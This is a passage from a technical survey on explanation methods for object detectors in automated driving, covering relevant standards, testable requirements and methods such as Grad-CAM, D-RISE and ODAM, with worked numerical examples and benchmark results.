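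Annex D of the standard covers safety-related properties of AI systems in about two pages. The contents list does not name these properties, but ISO describes them as a subset of the general AI properties in another standard, ISO/IEC 22989. That standard includes explainability, though the subset may not. Even if it does, Annex D does not oblige anyone to provide explanations, because it is "informative", ISO's term for material that contains no requirements.

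Annex G of the draft, which is also informative, is more concrete. Under training safety measures, it has headings for saliency maps, interpretable latent features (quantities inside the network that people can understand) and verifying feature selection. These appear alongside ordinary engineering techniques such as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples. ISO thus treats explanation methods as one set of tools engineers may choose from. ISO's website already marks the standard for revision.

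### Five uses for explanations

In a systematic review, Kuznietsov and colleagues sorted explanation methods for automated driving into five uses. Interpretable design builds the explanation into the model. An interpretable surrogate is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the original closely enough for people to study it instead. Interpretable monitoring checks the system while it runs. For example, a detector's monitor could raise an alarm when a "pedestrian" score depends mostly on the background. Auxiliary explanations, such as a heat map or the words "cyclist ahead", accompany an output for someone to read. Interpretable validation uses explanations during testing to look for weaknesses before they cause harm on the road.

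In their review, Kuznietsov and colleagues conclude that explanations are an essential tool for safe and trustworthy AI in driving. The vehicle rules don't go that far. The researchers took their requirements from the European Commission's ethics guidelines and a risk framework by the US standards agency NIST, both of which are voluntary and not written for cars. They note that no published requirements existed specifically for AI in automated driving.

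Measurement alone can also satisfy some of the requirements. Both frameworks include fairness, and the review cites work by Li and colleagues showing that detectors miss children and people with darker skin more often than other pedestrians. Finding such a bias takes labelled images and a count of the misses in each group. Explanations help afterwards, when engineers want to know whether the cause is low contrast, small size or something else in the training data, since each would need a different remedy.

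### Testable requirements for explaining a detector

None of these documents specifies what makes a good explanation of a detection. But the duties they set out, together with how detectors work, suggest five requirements that engineers can test. The thresholds for passing must depend on how the explanation is used, and they must be stricter for assessors than for developers.

1. The explanation concerns one detection. The UN rules require manufacturers to investigate individual events, and it is an inference from this that an explanation should be equally specific. For a test, an engineer can take an image with two pedestrians and cover the region that the explanation marks for one of them. That pedestrian's score should fall much further than the other's.

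2. It covers the box as well as the class. This is also an inference. The EU regulation calculates the time to a collision by dividing distance by relative speed, so a correct label in the wrong place is still dangerous. If a car travels at 10 metres per second and the detector places a stationary pedestrian at 30 metres when she is at 20, the software will assume it has three seconds when it has two. A method passes if it can explain the position separately from the class, and if changing the marked region actually shifts the box.

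3. It handles misses. This has the firmest basis in the texts, since the EU regulation names missed detections as a hazard, though it requires manufacturers to control that hazard and not to explain it. To test a method, an engineer gives it a labelled pedestrian for whom the detector produced no final box. The method should show whether every candidate scored too low or non-maximum suppression deleted a good one. A method that can only start from an existing detection fails.

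4. It is faithful. The UN rules contain a comparable condition for simulation, where manufacturers must show that their tools are credible before relying on the results. Applying the same condition to explanation methods is an inference, but a modest one. The basic test is to predict from the explanation how the detector's output will change when the input changes, and then to check; the details are harder and need separate treatment.

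5. It is fast enough for its use. No text sets a time limit, so this requirement comes entirely from the intended use. Crash investigators can wait overnight, while a monitor in a moving car has a fraction of a second. PointPillars, at 62 scans per second, takes about 16 milliseconds per scan. A method that reruns it 1,000 times to explain one detection needs about 16 seconds, and more than five minutes for a scan with 20 detections. That is acceptable in a laboratory but far too slow to influence braking. Engineers should therefore measure the time on the hardware that will run the method, with as many objects in the scene as the car is likely to meet.

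## Why do most explanation methods cover only image classification?

The best-known explanation methods fail most of these five requirements because researchers built them for image classifiers. Explaining why a classifier labeled an image "pedestrian" means explaining a single number, the pedestrian score, while a detector returns a list of boxes, and the number of boxes changes from image to image. Much of the mathematics still works on a detector, but researchers first have to decide which number to explain and how to find it again after changing the image.

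### Three ways to explain one score

Many explanations of detectors descend from three methods for classifiers: gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and RISE.

Gradient saliency is the oldest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with an imaginary classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. In that case the weights themselves show how much each pixel matters. A deep network is far more complicated, but for images very close to a given image $I_0$, a weighted sum approximates its score:

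$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, and $w$ is its gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel value. A pixel's saliency is the largest absolute gradient among its three colour values. The calculation takes a single backward pass through the network, the procedure also used in training to work out how to adjust the weights. The maps tend to be noisy. They also show only the effect of tiny changes, so a pixel with a small gradient may still belong to a region that the score depends on.

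Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, whose channels respond to larger structures such as object parts but still keep their rough positions. (A channel is one of the numbers that every grid cell holds, taken across the whole grid.) Grad-CAM has two steps:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

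In these formulas $y^c$ is the class score, $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation (value) of channel $k$ in one cell, and $Z$ is the number of cells. The first step averages the gradient over all cells to get one weight per channel. The second adds up the weighted channels, and ReLU sets negative results to zero, leaving only the cells that count in favour of the class. For an older classifier such as VGG, the map has only 14 × 14 cells, and software then enlarges it to cover the image.

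RISE needs no gradients and no access to the inside of the network. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover random parts of the image, run the classifier on each masked copy, and average the masks, giving more weight to those with high scores:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

$f(I \odot M_i)$ is the class score for the image under mask $i$, and $M_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if the mask leaves pixel $\lambda$ visible and 0 if it covers it. A pixel gets a high value if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible. RISE makes each mask by smoothly enlarging a small random grid and shifting it at random, because hiding scattered single pixels can make a network's output erratic. In one example, a classifier gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph of several sheep. RISE traced this to a black sheep, and the researchers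 suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

All three methods start from a single number, written as $S_c$, $y^c$ or $f$. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) name this as the main obstacle to using such methods directly on detectors. Their method, D-RISE, adapts RISE to detectors and outperformed the classifier methods in their tests.

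### Two pedestrians, one heat map

Selvaraju and colleagues point out that $y^c$ can be any differentiable output, so an engineer can apply Grad-CAM to the score of a single detection. The code will run without an error, but the resulting map may still be wrong.

For example, a feature map might have four cells in a row, with pedestrians in the second and fourth. One channel responds to people, with activations [0, 5, 0, 5]. The detector has put a box around each pedestrian, and an engineer wants to explain the first box. That box's score depends only on the second cell, so the gradient is [0, 0.8, 0, 0].

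Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 and multiplies the whole channel by this weight. The result, [0, 1, 0, 1], highlights both pedestrians equally, even though removing the second pedestrian's activation would not change the first pedestrian's score. The error comes from the averaging step, which discards the correct position contained in the gradient.

The averaging makes sense for the classifiers that inspired Grad-CAM, because they average each channel over the entire grid before calculating the class scores. With a weight of 0.8, the score for "pedestrian" is 0.8 × (0 + 5 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2, and its gradient is 0.2 in every cell. Grad-CAM again returns [0, 1, 0, 1], but this time the map is correct, because each pedestrian contributes 1 to the score of 2. The same map is therefore a good explanation of why a classifier finds a pedestrian in the image, but a bad explanation of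 why a detector finds one in a particular box.

If the engineer multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell, without averaging, the result for the first box is [0, 4, 0, 0]. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) explains detections this way, with some smoothing of the gradient.

The four-cell example is fairly close to real detectors. *G-CAME* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that for most one-stage detectors, the gradient of a predicted box is non-zero in just one cell of the final feature map. *ODSmoothGrad* (Gwon and Howell, 2023) uses a photograph of two Labradors to illustrate the difference between explaining a classifier and explaining a detector. Grad-CAM on a classifier produces one map for the class "Labrador", while ODSmoothGrad produces a separate map for each dog.

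Averaging can also mislead people about classifiers. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, found that averaging sometimes makes Grad-CAM highlight places the model did not use, often by making the highlighted area larger and smoother. Few people would notice this in a picture of a single large dog, but at a crossing full of pedestrians, the same fault makes it impossible to tell which person a map refers to.

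### Boxes that move, vanish or never appear

Cell-by-cell multiplication solves the problem of several objects in one class but does not explain the box. The head estimates each side of a 2D box as a number, and a pedestrian's class score contains no information about why the left edge lies where it does. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of surveys, argues, however, that methods that work on a continuous class score can also explain why a continuous output such as a box dimension tends in a certain direction.

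The gradient exists for such an output, but someone who doesn't know how the detector encodes its boxes could easily read the resulting map backwards. Grad-CAM's ReLU keeps only the regions that increase the number being explained. For a class score, an increase means more confidence. If the number is the position of the box's left edge, measured from the left border of the image, an increase makes the box narrower, while an increase in the position of the right edge makes it wider. Zhao and Chan avoid this confusion in FCOS, a one-stage detector that measures all four sides outwards from a central point, so their maps show which regions push each side outwards.

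There is also some evidence that explaining an object's class does not explain its location. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the brightest regions of Grad-CAM maps for a VGG classifier. The classifier's top answer was wrong for 30.4% of the images, and either the answer or the box was wrong for 56.5%. So for about 26% of the images, the classifier named the object correctly but the heat map gave a poor box. The classifier's training had not taught it to draw boxes or required it to use the whole object.

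Methods based on masks have a different difficulty. RISE needs one number per mask, but the detector returns a new list of boxes for every masked image, and nothing in the list identifies which box, if any, matches the original. If a mask covers the legs of the woman at the kerb, the detector may return a shorter box, a box in a slightly different place, two boxes or none. An engineer might use the highest "pedestrian" score in the list, but this fails when a second pedestrian is in view. A mask could hide the woman completely while the other person still scores 0.9, and hiding her would then appear on the map to have made no difference.

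The method therefore needs a rule for matching old boxes to new ones, and gradient methods can need one too. Gwon and Howell reduce noise by averaging the gradients from 20 copies of an image, each with slightly different random disturbances. They treat boxes in different copies as the same detection if their IoU is above 0.7. This threshold is part of the explanation method, not of the detector, and a different value could produce a different map.

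Score thresholds and non-maximum suppression cause abrupt changes that a gradient does not reflect. RetinaNet discards detections that score below 0.05, so a drop from 0.06 to 0.04 removes a detection, while the same drop from 0.86 to 0.84 has almost no effect.

Suppression makes it unclear which output an explanation is about. If two overlapping candidates for the woman at the kerb score 0.82 and 0.80, the first normally survives. If a mask then lowers the first score to 0.75 and leaves the second unchanged, the second survives instead. The first candidate's score has fallen by 0.07, but the score of the box in the final list has fallen by only 0.02, and that box is perhaps a few pixels to the side. Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects, and a developer looking for the cause of a shifted box needs to know which one the map shows.

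It is harder to explain why the detector missed the person behind her, because suppression deleted the correct box. A heat map for that box would show plenty of evidence for a pedestrian but not the deletion. Explaining the miss would require a record of which box removed which.

Detectors also lack an obvious layer for Grad-CAM to use. A typical classifier has one last convolutional layer, whereas RetinaNet has a pyramid of five grids. A box of 40 by 100 pixels covers 5 × 12.5 cells of the finest grid and less than a single cell of the coarsest. The head computes each score from only one grid. If a detection comes from the finest grid, its gradient is zero in the other four, and Grad-CAM returns a blank map there. Nguyen and colleagues choose a layer in each branch of the detector and adjust the size of the highlighted area to the scale of that branch. Even then, maps for large and small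 objects come from grids of different coarseness. A wide highlighted area around a nearby van may reflect only the size of the cells, but it could look as if the detector had relied on the van's surroundings.

Finally, a missed object may leave no output to explain. A classifier assigns a score to every class in every image, so an engineer can always ask why "pedestrian" got only 0.1. When a detector misses a pedestrian, its final list has no entry for her, and in the D-RISE paper Petsiuk and colleagues conclude that gradient methods have no starting point. That is true of the final list, but an engineer with access to the whole network can look at earlier scores. RetinaNet scored dozens of anchors around her before discarding them, and the engineer can compute the gradient of any of those scores. The engineer would still have to pick one, and neighbouring anchors can have low scores for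 different reasons. D-RISE avoids that choice by accepting a box that the engineer draws.

### Why researchers stayed with classifiers

Researchers could have tackled these problems earlier than they did. Several practical advantages kept them working on classifiers.

Shared benchmarks are one reason most explanation methods cover only image classification. Simonyan and colleagues used a network trained on 1.2 million images from the 2013 ImageNet competition, each with one of 1,000 class labels. Later researchers could download similar networks and compare their heat maps on the same pictures. In the RISE paper, Petsiuk and colleagues say they chose particular versions of their datasets so that they could compare fairly with published results. Two of their three datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO, come with a box around every labelled object and are standard benchmarks for detectors, but Petsiuk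 and colleagues used them to explain classifiers and needed the boxes only for the pointing game. Researchers already had the data to study detectors, but they had no earlier results to compare with.

Classifiers also take little work to explain. Simonyan and colleagues stressed that their maps required only one backward pass and no annotation beyond the image labels. In a street scene with 20 detections, an engineer who wants a map for each detection's class score and for each of the four sides of its box needs 100 maps, which someone then has to look at.

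Ready-made tools reinforce the habit of explaining image classifiers. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Asked why they chose a particular method, 52.9% named ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% named popularity, and 29.4% named rigorous research behind it. Respondents could give several reasons, and each person accounts for almost three percentage points. Still, the answers suggest that a method already available for classifiers has a large advantage over one that someone must first adapt to object detection.

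Adapting an explanation method to detectors can take substantial work. Gwon and Howell first wrote code that started from the anchors inside RetinaNet, but it would have been hard to transfer to other detectors. Their second version is easier to reuse because it starts from the finished outputs of Detectron2, a software library that contains many detectors. They acknowledge that this departs from the original method, which starts from the raw class score.

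Datasets with labelled parts favour classification as well. Some methods explain a decision through concepts, meaning features that people can name, such as "beak" or "red". To check whether a network represents beaks, researchers usually need images with labelled beaks. Caltech-UCSD Birds, a dataset of 200 bird species, includes such labels, and birdwatchers use beaks and wings to tell species apart. Street scenes rarely have comparable labels for elbows, handlebars or pushchair wheels, and parked cars hide many of these parts. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) lists the cost and availability of concept labels among the field's well-known problems.

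They also report that researchers have applied concept methods to object detectors, and prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with learned examples, have a successor for detection too. Movement is a larger omission for driving, and researchers who use a dataset of still bird photographs have no reason to work on it. According to Lee and colleagues, work on concepts in video is very sparse, although movement could help a car distinguish a real pedestrian from one pictured in an advertisement on a truck.

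### Does explaining the backbone explain the detector?

Researchers also had a better reason to begin with classifiers. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad note that many detectors are built on classification models, and that explanation methods for classifiers often provided the groundwork for later methods. One might hope that understanding the classifier behind RetinaNet's backbone means understanding most of RetinaNet.

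This hope depends on the backbone staying the same, but engineers usually fine-tune it, which means they continue training its weights on the new task. ImageNet training rewards a network for naming the main object in a picture, wherever it is. Detection training also rewards locating objects precisely and rejecting thousands of background candidates per image. A channel that responded to fur or feathers may change into one that helps find the lower edge of a car. Early layers, which respond to edges and colours, probably change less than later ones, but Grad-CAM uses the later layers.

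Even if the backbone were unchanged, explaining the original classifier would not necessarily explain the detector, because the detection head may use the same channels differently. Suppose that one channel responds to spoked wheels. In the classifier, a high value in this channel might raise the score for "mountain bike". A detection head trained on street scenes might use the same value to lower the score for "pedestrian", since most wheels in its training images belonged to cyclists. An engineer would need to find this connection to understand why the detector missed a woman pushing a bicycle. A heat map for the classifier could not show it, because the map explains a score from the classifier's final layer, which is not part of the detector.

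Some driving detectors, such as PointPillars, were not developed from a classifier, and labelled photographs would not help explain columns of lidar points. Detector research has thus gained useful mathematics from classifier research, such as gradients and random masks, but engineers have to apply it to the finished detector.

### How large is the gap?

Surveys give only indirect evidence that most explanation methods cover only image classification, because none of them counts how many methods can explain a detection. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) examined 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. It sorted them by the model's task, with categories for classification, regression, policy learning and "other". Detection had no category of its own, which suggests it was uncommon. Moshkovitz and colleagues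 used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 more recent papers from three machine learning conferences. They found that 46% demonstrated applications in computer vision, but their questions did not separate detection from classification.

*Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (2026) seems to contradict the claim that most explanation methods cover only classification. Its table lists 15 methods as suitable for classification and marks 11 of them as suitable for detection too. Grad-CAM is among the 11, although its basic version highlights both pedestrians in the example above. The table also wrongly marks gradient saliency as suitable for classification only, although Gwon and Howell had adapted it to detectors three years earlier. Whether the table contradicts the claim largely depends on what "suitable" means. Engineers can modify most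 of these methods to work with a detector, but far fewer methods explain a particular detection in their published form, and fewer still explain its bounding box.

The delay between a classifier method and its adaptations gives a more concrete picture:

| Method for classifiers | Year | Versions for detectors | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 2013 | ODSmoothGrad | 2023 |
| Grad-CAM | 2016 | DetGrad-CAM | 2019 |
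| | | SSGrad-CAM | 2022 |
| | | ODAM, G-CAME | 2023 |
| RISE | 2018 | D-RISE | 2020 |

Researchers in this small field sometimes overlooked one another's work. In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet proposed a method from the Grad-CAM family for object detection. That same year, Gwon and Howell described both DetGrad-CAM and SSGrad-CAM. They also wrote that DetGrad-CAM's maps single out individual objects, whereas Zhao and Chan considered its explanations specific only to a class.

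Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad's September 2025 review has the most direct figures on growth. They searched Google Scholar for texts containing both "Explainable AI" and "Object Detection" and found 1,070 from 2022, 1,910 from 2023 and 3,680 from 2024. They found another 1,880 from the first five months of 2025, or 376 per month, which is 4.2 times the monthly rate in 2022.

These figures count keyword hits, so they are a poor measure of the number of methods. A paper on drones that mentions explainable AI only in its last paragraph would count. There are also no comparison figures for explainable AI as a whole, so we cannot tell whether detection's share of the field grew. The growth rate also depends on the search phrase. The monthly rate in early 2025 was 23% above that of 2024 for "Explainable AI", but only 4% above it for "Explainable Artificial Intelligence". After reading a selection of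 the papers, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad called research on explaining detectors limited and fragmented, despite the thousands of hits.

By late 2026 the gap had narrowed, at least for camera images, and the topic was moving into the mainstream. *PhaseWin* (2026), which proposes a faster search for the image regions responsible for a model's output, cites papers on explaining detectors from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in 2021, 2025 and 2026, and from a 2024 CVPR workshop. It also cites a 2026 paper that applies attribution to end-to-end driving systems. *EIVE* (2026) provides instance-specific explanations for detection transformers, the family that began with DETR, and *PIEDet* (2026) builds the explanation into the detector.

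An engineer who wants to explain a single 2D box therefore no longer has to adapt a classifier method. Choosing among the newer methods is harder. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. With a detector, they would have to check the explanations of the class, the box's position and the effect of suppression separately.

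## How can a detection in a camera image be explained?

Engineers can explain a 2D detection in three main ways: hiding parts of the image and recording how the detector's output changes, computing gradients inside the network, or searching for a small set of image regions that reproduces the detection. Each method produces a heat map for one chosen box. The methods differ in how much access to the detector they need, how long they take to run, and whether they can explain the box's position separately from its class.

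### Hiding parts of the image

D-RISE (2020) keeps the random masks and the weighted average of RISE, but replaces the class score with a measure of how similar the detections in a masked image are to the original one. It describes every detection as a vector with three parts: the corner coordinates $L$, an objectness score $O$, and the list $P$ of class probabilities. The similarity between the target detection $d_t$ and a candidate $d_j$ from a masked image is a product:

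$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|}\cdot O_j$$

The middle factor is the cosine similarity of the two probability lists. It equals 1 when they have the same proportions and is close to 0 when their high probabilities are for different classes. Faster R-CNN's final outputs don't include an objectness score, so D-RISE omits the third factor for that detector. Because the factors are multiplied, a candidate in the wrong place or of the wrong class gets a low similarity even if everything else matches. D-RISE compares the target with all the candidates in a masked image and uses the highest similarity as that mask's weight.

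Suppose an engineer wants to explain the box around the woman at the kerb. One mask hides part of the parked car behind her. The best candidate has an IoU of 0.8 with the original box, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7, so this mask gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504. Another mask hides her head and chest. The best remaining candidate is a small box around her legs, which gives this mask a weight of 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.054.

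A pixel's value is the sum of the weights of all masks that leave it visible. With only these two masks, a pixel on her head gets 0.504, and a pixel on the hidden part of the car gets 0.054. A patch of sky that both masks leave visible gets 0.558, more than her head, so two masks are far too few. Over thousands of masks, the sky is visible about as often in low-weight masks as in high-weight ones, so its value falls back to the average.

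In most of their experiments, Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks, each made from a 16 × 16 grid whose cells stay visible with a probability of one half. Explaining one image on an NVIDIA V100 GPU took about 70 seconds for the one-stage detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. With YOLOv3, the 5,000 validation images of COCO would take four days. The time does not depend on the number of detections, because the engineer can compare the same outputs for the masked images with any number of target boxes.

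Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with two classifier methods on YOLOv3's detections in COCO:

| Measure | Gradient saliency | Grad-CAM | D-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, labelled box | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Pointing game, labelled outline | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.046 | 0.076 | 0.044 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.456 | 0.405 | 0.562 |

D-RISE scored best on every measure, though its lead over gradient saliency on deletion was tiny. The competition was also weak, because the two classifier methods explained only the class probability, while the deletion and insertion scores used D-RISE's own similarity measure, which includes the position of the box. These results mattered in 2020 because they showed that classifier methods could not simply be reused for detection, but they are a poor guide to choosing a method now.

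The individual maps were more informative. YOLOv3 relied on the tap to find a sink, although the tap lay outside the box. In another image, the detector drew too large a box around an umbrella. Petsiuk and colleagues computed the difference between the maps for this box and the correct one, and found that the umbrella's handle had caused the error. The detector also labelled a television as a microwave because of the objects around it.

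The coarse grid is a serious weakness for driving. In an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, each grid cell is 62.5 pixels wide and 37.5 pixels tall. The woman's box, at 40 by 100 pixels, is narrower than one cell, so few masks hide her without also hiding the adult standing 10 pixels to her right. A finer grid helps only if many more masks are used, and the maps already showed more speckles at 30 × 30.

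Nguyen and colleagues measured the problem on objects whose boxes cover at most 0.5% of the image. Only 0.9% of the heat in D-RISE's maps fell inside these boxes, compared with 18.4% for objects of all sizes. The woman at the kerb covers 0.67% of the image, and at twice the distance she would cover 0.17%.

D-RISE also does badly when a detector has only one class. Zhao and Chan tested it on CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowds in which every labelled object is a person, and the hottest point of its maps fell inside the right box only 1.5% of the time. They point out that class probabilities are less useful when there are few classes. With a single class, each probability list contains one number, and the cosine similarity of two such lists is always 1. A candidate with a "pedestrian" score of 0.05 then counts as much as one with 0.95, unless the detector also supplies an objectness score.

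### Following the gradient

Gradient methods avoid the thousands of runs but need access to the inside of the network. Several groups have repaired Grad-CAM's averaging step, which highlighted both pedestrians in the four-cell example. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) introduced DetGrad-CAM after finding that Grad-CAM highlighted all three boats in a picture when asked about the one on the right. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) proposed FullGrad-CAM for the same reason. Zhao and Chan's ODAM has had more testing:

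$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k}\Big)\circ A^k\Big)$$

Here $Y$ is any number the detector outputs for one box, $A^k$ is channel $k$ of a feature map, $\circ$ is cell-by-cell multiplication, and $\Phi$ smooths the gradient. Without smoothing, this is the multiplication that gave [0, 4, 0, 0] in the four-cell example.

The smoothing makes maps less noisy but can spread heat to neighbouring objects. If each cell's gradient becomes a weighted average of the previous cell, the cell itself and the next cell, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the example's gradient changes from [0, 0.8, 0, 0] to [0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0]. With the activations [0, 5, 0, 5], the map is [0, 2, 0, 0], which is still correct. But if the second pedestrian stood in the third cell, beside the first, the map would be [0, 2, 1, 0] and would assign heat to someone who had no effect on the score.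 ODAM limits this error by adjusting the amount of smoothing to the object's size.

In crowds, some heat still falls on the wrong objects. Zhao and Chan measured this as a share of all the heat that fell on labelled objects. For ODAM the share was 35% on COCO and 57% on CrowdHuman, compared with 71% and 95% for D-RISE. Overlapping boxes account for part of this, since a point can lie in two boxes. ODAM's share on COCO fell to 20% when measured with exact outlines instead of boxes. In a separate test on crowded scenes, people drew a box around the object they thought a heat map explained. They chose the right person 94% of the time with ODAM, 61% with D-RISE and 14% with Grad-CAM.

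ODAM also beat D-RISE on insertion for the one-stage detector FCOS, scoring 50.3 against 43.4 on a scale of 100, and was slightly ahead on deletion. One ODAM map took about 2 milliseconds, while D-RISE's 5,000 masks took about three minutes per image on the same hardware. At that speed, ODAM would need about 0.2 seconds to produce five maps for each of 20 detections in a street scene, not counting the time to run the detector. In another of Zhao and Chan's experiments, running Faster R-CNN and producing a single map took 0.21 seconds in total on an older graphics card.

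Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM (2022) repairs Grad-CAM differently. It keeps the averaged weight $w_k$ of each channel but multiplies the result by a "space map", which is the size of the gradient in each cell divided by the largest gradient in that channel:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k (w_k A^k)\circ S_k\Big), \qquad S_k = \frac{|\partial Y/\partial A^k|}{\max|\partial Y/\partial A^k|}$$

In the four-cell example, the weight is 0.2 and the space map is [0, 1, 0, 0], so the heat map is [0, 1, 0, 0], which correctly leaves out the second pedestrian. But the weight is still an average, so positive and negative gradients can cancel out. With a gradient of [0, 0.8, −0.8, 0], the weight would be zero and the channel would add nothing to the map, even though the first pedestrian's activation still raises the score. ODAM without smoothing would again give [0, 4, 0, 0].

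Another drawback of the average is that a feature's weight depends on how much of the grid it covers, so a map may highlight a teddy bear's nose and leave out its eyes and ears. To fix this, *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++* (Yamauchi, 2024) replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. On Faster R-CNN, it reached an insertion score of 0.94 for the class probability, compared with 0.92 for the 2022 version, 0.78 for D-RISE and 0.75 for ODAM. The D-RISE score is probably too low, because the test used only 1,000 masks for it to save time.

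G-CAME (Nguyen et al.) uses the gradient mainly to locate the object. It finds the cell where the gradient of the box's class score is non-zero, computes channel weights much as Grad-CAM does, and multiplies each channel by a Gaussian (a smooth bump) centred on that cell. With a standard deviation of one cell, the Gaussian falls from 1 at its centre to 0.61 one cell away and 0.14 two cells away, so Grad-CAM's faulty map [0, 1, 0, 1] becomes [0, 1, 0, 0.14].

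With the YOLOX detector, the hottest point in G-CAME's map lay in the right box for 98% of objects, against 86% for D-RISE, and each map took about half a second. But the bump guarantees much of this success, because it pushes the heat towards the object's centre whatever the detector used. Three cells from the centre, the bump's height is about 0.01, so if the detector relied on a crosswalk there, G-CAME would remove about 99% of the evidence. This makes G-CAME a poor choice for engineers looking for such shortcuts.

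*EIVE* explains detections by DETR and similar transformers using attention weights, which the network already computes, so it needs no gradients. Each output slot gathers information from the image through these weights. EIVE finds the slot that best represents the object in the last layer, follows it back through earlier layers, and merges the attention maps. It combines ordinary averages with geometric ones, which favour places that receive attention in every layer. A cell with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in two layers has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric average of 0.3. On the standard scores, EIVE performed as well as or better than earlier methods and took much less time.

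However, attention is weaker evidence than a gradient. Zhao and Chan warn that a network may attend to a feature and then not use it in the output. In one of their examples, DETR's encoder, which processes the whole image first, attended to the area around a remote control, but ODAM's map for the class score showed that the detector used less of this context than the attention suggested.

### What does a map for the left edge mean?

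D-RISE, G-CAME and Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM give one map per detection. ODAM and ODSmoothGrad can give five, one for the class score and one for each side of the box.

Suppose FCOS places the left edge of the woman's box at pixel column 300. FCOS measures each side outwards from a central point, so ODAM's map for this edge shows which features move it further left, to column 299 and beyond. Zhao and Chan found that these features usually lie at the object's outer limits, so the map might highlight the woman's elbow.

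If the engineer reverses the sign of the gradient, the map shows what pulls the edge inwards, and these features tend to lie further inside the object. When ten people ranked four versions of such maps by how well they explained a box, the outward version did best, with an average rank of 2.1, and the inward version did worst, with 3.0. The inward map is still useful when a box is too narrow and cuts off a pedestrian's arm, because it shows what kept the edge from moving further out.

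Gwon and Howell's ODSmoothGrad computes the gradient of each box coordinate with respect to every pixel in the image. It builds on gradient saliency, which ignores the sign of the gradient, so the left-edge map shows which pixels affect the edge but not in which direction they move it. To check the maps, they divided each object's labelled outline into thirds and measured how much of the left-edge map overlapped the left third and how much the middle. They report a significant overlap with the expected side for both RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, but they tested only detections with scores above 0.9. Some maps also highlighted features outside the object. The check assumes that the left edge should depend on the left side of the object, which is reasonable, but an engineer investigating a misplaced edge would want to find out what it actually depends on.

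Zhao and Chan show such a case, in which a detector found a surfboard with high confidence but misplaced the right edge of the box. The map for that edge highlighted a person's leg in one detection and the horizon in another. A map for the class "surfboard" would have helped little, since the class was correct. In a street scene, a left-edge map that highlighted the parked car's bumper would similarly suggest that the detector had confused the woman's outline with the car's.

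Methods that combine class and position in one number cannot make this distinction directly. D-RISE gave a low weight to the mask that hid the head and chest, partly because the box shrank and partly because the objectness fell, and the final map mixes the two effects. An engineer could weight the masks by IoU alone, or by the position of the best-matching box's left edge, and get a separate map for each from the same 5,000 runs. This would require only a small code change, but Petsiuk and colleagues did not test it.

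### Searching for the regions that matter

The newest family of explanation methods came with a new kind of detector. Grounding DINO takes an image and a written description of what to find, and mixes text and image features in several stages. Florence-2 is more like a chatbot and writes out each object's class and coordinates as text. In *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that gradient methods did poorly on Grounding DINO. They attribute this to the mixing of text and image features, which also affects the gradients.

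Their own method, Visual Precision Search, needs only the detector's outputs. It divides the image into about 100 patches of similar colour and ranks them by how much they contribute to one detection. Let $g(S)$ be the best match to the target box when only the patches in set $S$ are visible, where a match is the candidate's IoU with the target multiplied by its score for the target class. If $V$ is the set of all patches, the search tries to make this sum as large as possible:

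$$F(S) = g(S) + 1 - g(V \setminus S)$$

The first term, the "clue score", is high if the chosen patches are enough for the detector to find the object. The rest, the "collaboration score", is high if the detector fails once these patches are hidden.

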